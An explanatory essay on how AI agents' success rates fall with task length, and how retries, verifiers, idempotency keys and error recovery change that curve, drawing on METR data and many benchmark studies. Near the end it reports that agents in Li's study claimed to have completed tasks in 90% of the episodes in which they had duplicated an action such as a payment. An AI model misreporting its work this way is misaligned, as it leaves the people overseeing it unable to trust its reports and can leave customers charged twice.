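Errors in the recorded task lengths also flatten the curve, because some tasks are plotted as shorter or longer than they really are. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about threefold of a task's true length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks have no usable timing, so METR relies on an expert's value for them. METR tentatively guesses that removing this noise would lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, which would cut the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon by about 40%. However, METR cannot rule out a much smaller or larger effect.

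Length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between log length and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all models, which predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all twelve of their measures. The curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI even though their lengths differ up to 15-fold. If an agent's horizon lies in that range, its success rate will appear to fall very gradually as tasks get longer, however its hazard changes during a task.

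METR found that task length was strongly related to success in competitive programming but only weakly related in questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than one about a short video. The product model predicts that success falls as the number of steps grows, so it predicts no decline where extra length adds no steps.

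### Two curves that fit equally well

Even with perfect timings, the data would not show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. When matched at the 50% horizon, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and a logistic curve with METR's average slope differ by at most three percentage points between a quarter of the horizon and four times the horizon. Ord reports that the logistic fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison. When METR tested how well various curves predicted results on held-out task families, the Weibull did about as well as most versions of the logistic. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, so the differences in slope between models may be mostly noise.

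The Weibull and logistic curves give very different horizons at high reliability. Ord states that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. The gap depends on the slopes being compared and is only about sixfold for the two curves in the table, but either gap is large for anyone who needs 99% reliability. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but his main conclusion is that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

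Settling the matter would take many very short, well-written tasks. At the task length where the Weibull curve predicts 99% success, the logistic curve predicts 99.8%. A thousand attempts on different tasks of that length would give about ten failures under the Weibull curve and two under the logistic, so a few badly written tasks could decide the result. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing 99% horizons. It would need many more tasks, all very short, and the estimates would be sensitive to broken ones. The 99% horizon for humans in the table is 0.4 seconds, which is an extrapolation because no task in the suite is that short.

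### What could make the hazard fall

A κ below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task proceeds, and recovering from errors isn't enough to cause that. An agent that repairs half of its mistakes at every stage has half the hazard throughout, so κ is still 1. For recovery to lower κ, the agent would have to get better at catching errors as it proceeds, perhaps because it accumulates working code and tests to check against.

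A risk that comes only once has a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the instructions, which makes the attempt fail, and a constant hazard after that. The ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is then 3.7 instead of 3.1, and its success rate falls from 90% to 10% over a 42-fold increase in task length instead of 22-fold. This happens even though the later steps are still independent and an error in any of them still causes failure. The one-time risk would also account for some of the failures on very easy tasks.

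Another explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty, while the hazard stays constant during each one. For example, half the tasks of every length could be hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Failures on short tasks would come mostly from the hard half. On long tasks, the agent would almost never complete the hard half, so the average success rate would depend on the easy half and fall slowly. Task length would have to increase 124-fold for the success rate to fall from 90% to 10%, and the 50% horizon would be 4.5 times the 80% horizon. Both figures are close to those for METR's average slope.

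The Beta example with correlated steps goes further. With a step success rate r that follows a Beta(9,1) distribution, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

9/(9 + n) = 1/(1 + n/9).

This is METR's formula with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of nine steps. So a population of tasks can produce an exact logistic curve even when the product model holds exactly for each task.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao has since worked out how general it is. Any logistic horizon curve with β of at most 1, or Weibull curve with κ of at most 1, is an average of constant-hazard curves. For a logistic curve, β is at most 1 exactly when the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon. In Zhao's fits to the current data, this holds for nine of the ten models with the longest horizons, and the tenth, Gemini 3 Pro, narrowly misses.

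He also asked which other patterns within tasks could produce the same curve. In his model, each task has its own difficulty, but all tasks share a Weibull shape, which I will call w to distinguish it from the average curve's κ. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can only lower the apparent shape, so a Weibull horizon curve with a given κ is compatible with any w from κ upwards. A κ of 0.6 could therefore come from tasks in which the hazard falls, stays constant or rises.

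This undermines both of Ord's inferences. A κ below 1 does not show that hazards fall during a task. If the average curve had been exactly exponential, as he first thought, it would have supported the product model only if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. If their difficulty varied at all, a constant average hazard would mean that the hazard within tasks was rising.

### What repeated runs show

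τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of agents that use tools and talk to users, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If all tasks had the same success rate p and attempts were independent, pass^k would equal p^k. Data from repeated runs are too scarce. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes researchers for often reporting only the average success rate, often from a single run.

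The formula p^k fails badly where data exist. Khanal and colleagues report systematic violations of it. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 19.3% of individual attempts succeeded. If all tasks had been equally difficult, about 0.03% of them would have passed five times in a row, but 13.8% did. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed all five times.

METR's data show the same pattern at a fixed task length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all the models in METR's current data, every run had the same result for 83%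 of model-task pairs. If runs were independent, with the success rates given by METR's curve, that figure would be about 60%.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, gathered several collections of repeated attempts, mostly at coding tasks. Between 22% and 41% of the model-task pairs were mixed, meaning that the model sometimes succeeded at the task and sometimes failed. In two of the collections, a model attempted each of 500 coding tasks ten times, and 41% and 35% of the tasks were mixed. If every task had the same success rate, anywhere from 10% to 90%, at least 65% would have been mixed. Outside coding, 29% to 41% of pairs were mixed on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, depending on the domain. In a collection covering 17 models and ten domains, about 70% of the variation in outcomes was between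 model-task pairs, and most of what could be predicted came from differences between tasks rather than models.

Retrying barely helps with some failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of multi-stage analytical tasks. In one category, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at any task right, and the failures recurred from attempt to attempt. In another, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 (the chance that all three attempts succeed) equalled its pass@3 (the chance that at least one does), so it got each task right either three times or not at all.

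When an agent succeeds at a task on some attempts and fails on others, the attempts might differ in how well they start. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether monitors could pick out the failing runs early, comparing only runs of the same task by the same model. Random scoring would rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one 50% of the time, and the early monitors did so 50% to 55% of the time. For one set of weaker agents the figure rose to 65% after 20 turns, but for a stronger coding model it was still at chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a bad start usually decides the outcome, because a bad start may leave few traces the monitors can detect.

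### Testing the hazard within tasks

Wide differences in difficulty make the mixture explanation likely, but they don't show that the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao found a way to test this with repeated runs. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a ten-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally demanding 20-minute task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. This holds for each task separately, so it also holds on average across easy and hard tasks.

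In the Beta example, if r varies between tasks, two runs of a 20-step task both succeed with probability 9/49, or 18%, which is exactly the success rate of a single run on 40 steps. If r varies between attempts instead, the chance of two successes is (9/29)², or 10%, which matches a single run on about 84 steps. In that case the hazard does fall during a task, because the attempts that survive tend to be those with a high r. In general, the equivalent task is 2^(1/w) times as long, so the factor is more than two for a falling hazard and less than two for a rising one. The factor would be one if every task were either always or never solved.

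Zhao applied this to METR's public data. For the five models with the longest horizons in the older release, he estimated factors between 1.2 and 1.4, using only pairs of runs from different batches, and all five uncertainty ranges excluded two. In the newer release, he could apply the same method to five such models. Their factors were between 1.4 and 1.6, and three of the five ranges excluded two. None of the analyses he counts as formal evidence had a range entirely above two, so he found no sign of a falling hazard within tasks. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who required four successes instead of two. On average, this shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, whereas a constant hazard predicts four. This result agrees with Zhao's but comes from the same data.

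The case for a rising hazard is much weaker than the case against inferring a falling one. When Zhao used only tasks from the newer release that had actual human timings, the ranges for all ten leading models included a constant hazard. Any hidden correlation between runs makes them agree more often, which looks like a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches removes only the correlation within a batch. The method also assumes that difficulty is equally spread at every task length, which can't be checked with the data.

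Even a firm result would have two possible explanations. An agent may become more likely to fail as a task goes on because its errors compound. Alternatively, longer tasks may involve harder kinds of work, so that an eight-hour task isn't equivalent to two four-hour tasks in a row. METR's suite can't distinguish these explanations because each task has only one length. Researchers would need to cut the same task off at several points and run each version repeatedly, or observe directly whether agents recover from their errors.

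### The curve for a single task

Success on a single task can rise much more sharply than the benchmark average. Suppose improvement in agents stretches all horizons by the same factor, as the steady κ and growing s in Hamilton's fits suggest. If the hazard is constant within each task, a task's success rate goes from 10% to 90% while horizons grow 22-fold, as in the product model. If w is 2, roughly what Zhao's estimates for the newer release imply, the same rise takes less than fivefold growth. The average over tasks of the same length takes about 160-fold growth, because the hard tasks make the transition much later than the easy ones.

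The difference also affects the published horizons. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), refitted the data with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. According to Zhao's account, Moss found that the 80% horizon changes by about an order of magnitude depending on whether it is based on a typical task of a given length or the average over all tasks of that length. METR's curve uses the average, which suits someone who will give an agent a random assortment of tasks but makes progress on any particular task look more gradual than it probably is.

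## Trying again after a detected error

In the product model, every error is final, but an agent that opens the wrong flight's page can go back and open the right one. Retries can raise a very low composite success rate to a respectable one, though they help only with errors that are detected, either by the agent or by a separate verifier such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Agents are unreliable judges of their own work.

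### Unlimited tries and an imperfect check

Suppose a check catches a wrong step with probability d, and the agent then repeats the step with the same chance of error q as before. Let q′ be the chance that the step is still wrong when the agent moves on. This happens if the agent errs and the check misses it, which has probability q(1 − d). If the check catches the error, which has probability qd, the agent is back where it started. So

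q′ = q(1 − d) + qd·q′, which gives q′ = q(1 − d)/(1 − qd).

With q = 5% and d = 90%, q′ is 0.52%. On a 100-step task, retries raise S from 0.6% to 59%. The derivation assumes that a new try is as likely to succeed as the first and that a failed try has no lasting effects. Both assumptions are often false.

The effect of retries is simpler to express in odds. Without the check, the odds of a correct step are (1 − q)/q, or 19 to 1 in the example. With it, they are (1 − q)/(q(1 − d)), or 190 to 1. Retries multiply the odds by 1/(1 − d), here ten, whatever the agent's skill. Plotted against the log odds of a correct step without the check, the composite curve therefore shifts earlier but keeps exactly the same width. Plotted against log q, its width hardly changes, since q has to fall 18-fold with retries and 22-fold without them to raise S from 10% to 90%. If failure rates halved every year,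 retries would let the agent reach a given success rate a little over three years earlier, but the rise from 10% to 90% would take almost as long as before.

With the same retries, task success rises over a range of step accuracy p that is eight times as wide. Weakly correlated steps had a similar effect for a similar reason. When d is 90%, the agent behaves as if the task had about ten steps with no retries, instead of 100.

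A check can also reject a correct step. If it does so with probability f, the odds of a correct step among those it accepts are multiplied by (1 − f)/(1 − d) instead of 1/(1 − d), and the average number of tries per step is

1/((1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − d)).

When f is 20%, the multiplier in the example falls from ten to eight and S from 59% to 52%, while the average step takes 1.3 tries instead of 1.05. A check that rejects half of all steps at random has a multiplier of one, so it doubles the work without improving S. An extremely strict check can still be worthwhile. If it rejects 90% of correct steps and 99.9% of wrong ones, S is 95%, but each step takes more than ten tries on average.

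False alarms do more damage when the agent has no tries left. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a coding agent with one attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. When a language model screened the patches and discarded those it judged less than 50% likely to be right, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the screen discarded some correct patches and the agent could not try again.

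### A fixed number of tries

Suppose the check is perfect but the agent has only r tries at each step. A step fails only if all r tries fail, so its failure rate is q^r and S = (1 − q^r)^n. The table compares this with other arrangements for a 100-step task.

| Retries at each step | p at S = 10% | p at S = 90% | Width in p | q at S = 50% | Fall in q from S = 10% to S = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
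| None | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 21.6-fold |
| Unlimited, d = 90% | 0.811 | 0.990 | 0.18 | 0.065 | 18-fold |
| Three tries, d = 90% | 0.834 | 0.990 | 0.16 | 0.063 | 16-fold |
| Three tries, d = 100% | 0.717 | 0.898 | 0.18 | 0.190 | 2.8-fold |

With three tries and a perfect check, the rise is about eight times wider in p than without retries but three times narrower in log q, because it now happens at much higher failure rates. Without retries, q has to fall from 2.3% to 0.1%, which is 2.2 percentage points and a factor of more than 20. With three tries, it has to fall from 28% to 10%, which is 18 points but only a factor of 2.8. Halving q now cuts a step's failure rate eightfold, which would take three halvings without retries.

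Retries make the rise in success sharper on the log q axis. If the failure rate q halved every year, success would climb from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half, compared with almost four and a half years for an agent that never retries. If q were inversely proportional to the square root of training compute, the same climb would take about eight times as much compute, compared with nearly 500 times without retries.

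However, the extra steepness depends on nearly perfect detection. When the check misses one error in ten, the agent with three tries needs q to fall 16-fold, not much less than an agent without retries needs. At 99% detection, it needs q to fall about fourfold. As the agent improves, it soon almost never runs out of tries, and most of the remaining errors are ones the check missed. Those fall only in proportion to q, so most of the extra steepness disappears.

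Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, separate the same two ways of failing. If the check rejects a share ρ of attempts and a share α of accepted results are wrong, a step with R tries fails with probability

ρ^R + (1 − ρ^R)α.

More tries shrink the first term but don't change α. In one of their examples, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 tries per step, the agent completes every step correctly at least 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. For long tasks, the accuracy of the check is the harder requirement, because keeping the same reliability on a task twice as long would take only one more try per step but would require halving the share of accepted results that are wrong.

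### Retrying a step or the whole task

Many systems check only the finished product and start again from the beginning if it is wrong. This discards any correct work from the failed attempt. Suppose a task has two parts, and the agent gets each one right half the time. If the agent attempts the whole task twice, it has a 44% chance of getting both parts right in at least one attempt. If it can keep any correct part and retry only what was wrong, with up to two tries at each part, the chance of completing the task is 56%.

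The gap grows enormously with length. The next table uses a 500-step task and assumes a perfect check throughout.

| Strategy | S at p = 0.99 | q at S = 50% | Width in p | Fall in q from S = 10% to S = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.7% | 0.0014 | 0.004 | 21.8-fold |
| Up to 100 whole attempts | 48% | 0.0099 | 0.006 | 1.8-fold |
| One retry per step | 95% | 0.037 | 0.053 | 4.7-fold |

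Allowing one retry per step succeeds far more often than making 100 attempts at the whole task, and it takes about 505 steps on average instead of up to 50,000. If the task were twice as long, one retry per step would still succeed 90% of the time, but the number of whole attempts needed for an even chance of success would rise from about 105 to about 16,000. Liu and colleagues likewise derive that the work required grows exponentially with complete restarts and linearly with reliable local retries.

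Whole-task retries produce the steepest curve of the three on the log q axis, even though they help less. To succeed within 100 attempts, an agent needs a single-attempt success rate of only about 1%, and around that level p^n is very sensitive to small changes in q. If the agent's error rate on the 500-step task falls from 1.4% to 0.75%, its chance of success within 100 attempts rises from 10% to 90%. A developer who allows many attempts and reports only whether any succeeded could therefore see a much more abrupt gain than the product model predicts for a single attempt.

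Experiments with real models provide only a loose comparison. Liu and colleagues paired 500 mathematics problems into 250 two-part tasks and required both answers to be right in the same run. Average success across eight reasoning models was 8% with one attempt and 33% with the largest budget (128 attempts for all but one model). These figures don't isolate the effect of retrying, because text-generation settings differed between single attempts and larger budgets, and both answers had to fit within one length limit. The experiments that kept an answer to the first problem and continued to the second measured success only on the second, so they don't test the reliability guarantee for local retries.

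Restarting has an advantage when steps fail together. If an agent misreads its instructions in 15% of attempts, retrying single steps can't raise its success rate above 85%, but restarting gives it another chance to read them correctly. One restart raises the limit to 98% if the failure is detected and the misreadings are independent across attempts. An agent that also makes errors in single steps would do best to retry those steps first and restart only if the retries keep failing.

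### Failures that recur on every try

Some failures recur because the agent lacks a skill or misunderstands what the task requires. Retrying doesn't fix these stubborn failures. Suppose the agent's error rate on the 500-step task is still 1% per step, but a tenth of the errors are stubborn. With one retry per step, the agent's chance of completing the task is then 58% instead of 95%, and even unlimited retries raise it only to 61%.

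The effect on the curve depends on how stubborn failures change as agents improve. If they remain a tenth of all failures, unlimited retries cut the failure rate about tenfold, just as they do when a check catches 90% of errors. The curve shifts earlier on the log q axis and keeps roughly the same width. If stubborn failures stay at 0.1% of steps while the other errors disappear, S levels off at 61%, so the transition never finishes. In both cases retries seem to work well at first because they remove the occasional slips, but the stubborn failures remain.

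An average success rate can overstate how much retries help. Iyengar analyzed public data from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solved problems from the competition mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them. The measured success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

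### What thousands of attempts can solve

The data came from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling that drew 10,000 answers per problem. It measured coverage, or pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For many problems, the models produced a correct answer only rarely. According to Iyengar, the study found that coverage grows smoothly with the number of attempts, often as a power law over several orders of magnitude.

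This seems odd, because repeated attempts at a single problem do not produce a power law. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability s, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − s)^k, or about exp(−sk), which falls exponentially with k. Coverage of that problem rises from 10% to 90% as k grows about 22-fold, the same factor that separates 10% from 90% on the log q axis.

Schaeffer and a different group of co-authors proposed an explanation in 2025, which Iyengar summarises: the power law comes from a wide spread of success rates with many problems close to zero. Suppose the density of s near zero is proportional to s^(α−1). The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then approximately

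∫ c·s^(α−1)·exp(−sk) ds = c·Γ(α)·k^(−α),

where c is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, which here only contributes another constant. The easy problems drop out quickly, and the remaining ones are harder and harder. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, α would be 1 and the unsolved share would be 1/(k + 1). This is the same kind of averaging that can turn constant hazards on individual tasks into a slowly falling curve for a whole benchmark.

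For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage of the MATH problems rose from 61% at ten attempts to 98% at 10,000. Over that range, each fivefold increase in attempts roughly halved the unsolved share. So most of the 44 apparently hopeless problems were not strictly stubborn, though a problem that takes thousands of attempts to solve is stubborn for most purposes. Some late successes may also have been lucky guesses, since many MATH answers are short numbers or expressions.

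The same spread of difficulty can hide the steep curve for whole-task retries in a benchmark average.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it is useful only if the right attempt can be identified. Voting can select an answer without a verifier, but it will not select a correct answer that appears only once in thousands of attempts. Proof checkers are nearly ideal verifiers because they accept only valid proofs. Unit tests, which run a program on selected inputs, are less reliable, and *Large Language Monkeys* warned that software tests can both accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

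The odds rule for steps applies to whole tasks too. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, and the agent submits the first attempt that the verifier accepts, the odds that the submission is right are

s/(1 − s) × (1 − f)/(1 − d).

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. Iyengar derives the same ceiling in a different notation.

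For long tasks the ceiling can be very low. With a perfect verifier, 100 attempts at the 500-step task gave 48%. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in ten, the agent will almost certainly submit something, but that answer will be right only 6% of the time. Checking every step with the same 90% detection rate and unlimited retries gives 60%, because the check multiplies the odds of being right at each step. Step-level checks have this advantage only where they are as accurate as a final check. For some tasks the finished product is much easier to judge than a half-finished one, as when a program either runs or crashes.

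Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for programs. They sampled solutions to the short Python exercises in two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and used the original tests as the verifier. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using extended versions of the benchmarks, which have many more tests. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Some weaker models' accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time. With that verifier, those models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many attempts they made.

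Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for accepting a wrong program. When this penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models shown, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. This is again because the exercises vary in difficulty. Easy exercises pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The decline was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, which could use many more attempts when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

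*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted, and the share of wrong ones grew with the number of attempts the problem had needed. Language models used as judges underestimated that share. It grows because right answers are rarer on harder problems, while the verifier still accepts some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 1% of wrong answers and all right ones. If one attempt in ten passes, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if only one in 50 passes, about half are.

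Iyengar's results are compatible with those of Stroebl and colleagues because the two papers measure different rates. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, while the main comparison in Stroebl and colleagues concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. In Iyengar's results, the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost in step with ability. But a strong model makes fewer mistakes, so even if they are more plausible, they can still be a small share of the programs that pass. If a weak model were right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, then at those acceptance rates 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

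So far we have treated d as constant, so retries have moved the composite curve by a constant distance on the log-odds axis. But on HumanEval, d fell from 98.5% for the weakest model to 69% for GPT-4o, which reduces the multiplier 1/(1 − d) from 67 to about three. If checks on real tasks also catch a smaller share of stronger models' errors, retries help weak models much more than strong ones and make the curve rise more gradually on that axis. Iyengar found that verifiers that give a score instead of a verdict can avoid this loss. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 such verifiers accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two models. After he reset the passing score so that each model's right answers passed equally often, only nine did, which is what chance would produce.

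Checking the same answer several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. On 500 MATH problems, Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen language-model judge with the majority of nine verdicts. Averaged over all answers, one verdict multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 and nine verdicts by 1.79, so the extra verdicts didn't help. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where using nine verdicts instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the model made 64 attempts.

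Each ceiling depends on the verifier, and a better verifier raises it. Most of the evidence also comes from short exercises with an automatic answer key. Still, forecasts that extend a coverage curve to large budgets leave out the ceiling. When Iyengar tested such forecasts against real verifiers, they were off by 6 to 24 percentage points.

### Actions an agent cannot safely repeat

All the formulas assume that a failed try does no harm. That is reasonable for a draft or a calculation but not for a payment. If an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees an error even though the payment went through, which is a false alarm in the retry formulas. On a step that is safe to repeat, a false alarm leads to one extra try, but here the extra try charges the customer a second time.

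Such errors limit S however skilled the agent is. Suppose a task has 20 payments, each with a 1% chance of a lost confirmation, and the agent resends whenever it sees an error. Even if it makes no other mistake, it will pay someone twice in 18% of tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists what makes a retry safe: evidence of whether the first action took effect, a service that discards duplicates, or a way to reconcile the records afterwards.

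In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused faults at different moments in simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. Their simplest method retried a failed request up to three times. When the confirmation was lost, this duplicated an action in 53% of trials with two small Llama models, 66% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with GLM-5.2. In trials that Gemini and GLM could complete without a fault, they recovered 78% of the time when the fault came before the action took effect, with no duplicates, and 21% of the time when it came after. On four tasks where a fault interrupted the action halfway, retrying never worked, because the first attempt had left the system in a state that the second could not handle.

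Agents can duplicate far fewer actions if they check whether a request succeeded before resending it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) told nine models to perform every action exactly once on six simulated services. Six leading models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the episodes with a lost confirmation, because they usually checked the service's records first. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the six, so the high rate in *UndoBench* is probably due more to automatic resending than to the model. When Li added software that resent failed requests without notifying the model, the share of episodes in which every action was performed exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

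Checking the records before resending a request fails when the original is still on its way, because the records show nothing, just as they would if it had been lost. An agent that always finishes the job when a request is lost must resend here too, and it will create a duplicate if the original arrives late enough. Li proves that no policy based only on checking the records can both always finish the job and avoid duplicates unless the delay has a known limit. The six leading models created duplicates in 56% of the episodes with a delayed request. They did so in 74% of the episodes in which the network delivered a request twice, where the agent saw no error.

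Waiting longer helps when delays are short and predictable. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour before checking and resending performed every action exactly once in only 84% of episodes. An idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent resends a request, works better because the service can detect and ignore the repeat. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across four models. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second. In *UndoBench*, services that detected repeats by themselves raised recovery from a lost confirmation to 97%.

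Both benchmarks deliberately cause a fault in almost every trial, so their percentages do not measure how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. Their results do indicate that a better agent is not always enough to make a step safe to repeat, because some duplicates depend on what the service can recognise. Developers also cannot rely on the agent to report duplicates, since Li's agents reported that they had completed the task in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

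## How agents' own errors affect the rest of a run

In long runs, an error can sit in a file or in the agent's notes for many steps and lead to other errors before it becomes visible. For example, an agent that has paid a supplier twice without noticing cannot ask for the money back, and if it then balances the accounts, it starts from a wrong figure. The retry formulas leave this out, because in them a check catches an error immediately or never.

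### Errors that do not end the run at once

Wang and colleagues describe such runs with a three-state model. A run starts clean. At each step, a clean run has probability q of becoming contaminated, meaning it contains an error that has not yet ruined the task. At each step, a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

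Once a run is contaminated, recovery and final failure compete at every step, so the error proves fatal with probability b/(r + b). If errors are rare, the long-run hazard is therefore about

qb/(r + b).

Wang and colleagues give an example with q set to 3% and b to 5%. If the agent never recovers, the long-run hazard is 3% per step and 11% of runs survive 100 steps. With a recovery rate r of 25%, only one error in six is fatal, the hazard drops to about 0.5%, and 64% of runs survive. The surviving runs include some that are still contaminated at the end. The share of runs that finish clean, which is the composite success rate for a task that tolerates no remaining errors, rises from 5% to 58%. When r is zero, this share equals the product model's p^n.

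Recovery mostly shifts the curve toward higher error rates on the log q axis. For 100 steps with r at 25%, clean finishes reach 50% at an error rate of 3.9% instead of 0.7%. The rise is also somewhat wider, since q has to fall 30-fold instead of 22-fold to take S from 10% to 90%. This difference almost disappears at 1,000 steps. Plotted against p, the rise for 100 steps is about seven times as wide with recovery as without it. If error rates halved every year, an agent that recovers at this rate would reach 50% success two and a half years before one that never recovers.

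Delayed failure also makes the hazard rise during a run. A clean run cannot fail at its next step, because it has to become contaminated first. With no recovery, the hazard in the example starts at zero, reaches 1.7% after 20 steps and then approaches 3%. Zhao's analysis weakly suggests that the hazard rises within tasks, and hidden damage is one possible cause.

### Errors in the history

The three-state model leaves out the possibility that an error makes further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested for this with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the language model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running sum and reports the result. The words determine each step and the dictionary contains all the knowledge needed, so any mistake is a failure to carry out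 a known plan.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result.

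The models remained almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The errors came mainly from having to keep track of the sum while doing both. Multiplying the success rates for the two separate skills would therefore have predicted much longer error-free runs than the models managed.

Accuracy per turn also fell as a run went on. This measure compares each new sum with the one the model reported just before, so an earlier mistake does not automatically make later turns wrong. To test whether the decline came from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone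 had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their experiment supports a causal claim because they set the number of errors in each history. In ordinary runs, a history may contain many errors because the task is harder or the model is weaker, but neither can explain the difference in their experiment.

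Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they got worse as errors in the history increased. One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a series of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

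Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 reasoning models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Written reasoning alone did not prevent the effect, because Gemma3 models that reasoned only when prompted still did worse after a history containing errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to solve the task instead of continuing the text. They also point out that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn from scratch, and that the reasoning they inspected did not refer to earlier answers. An agent that has written a mistake to a database may not be protected in this way, since it has to build on the database's contents.

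Other remedies had mixed results. Asking the model to recheck its last sum at every turn helped Gemma3 early in a run, but the extra text filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Rechecking made almost no difference to the reasoning versions of Qwen3, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this also shortens the history and works only for tasks in which the old turns no longer matter.

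Sinha and colleagues also asked why larger models are more reliable at a task that needs no extra knowledge. Larger models may contain redundant internal circuits whose errors average out. If so, combining many answers from a small model might have the same effect. To test this, the researchers sampled several answers per turn from Gemma3 12B, using about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would, and took the most common one. This helped only slightly and did not match a larger model, let alone the same model with reasoning.

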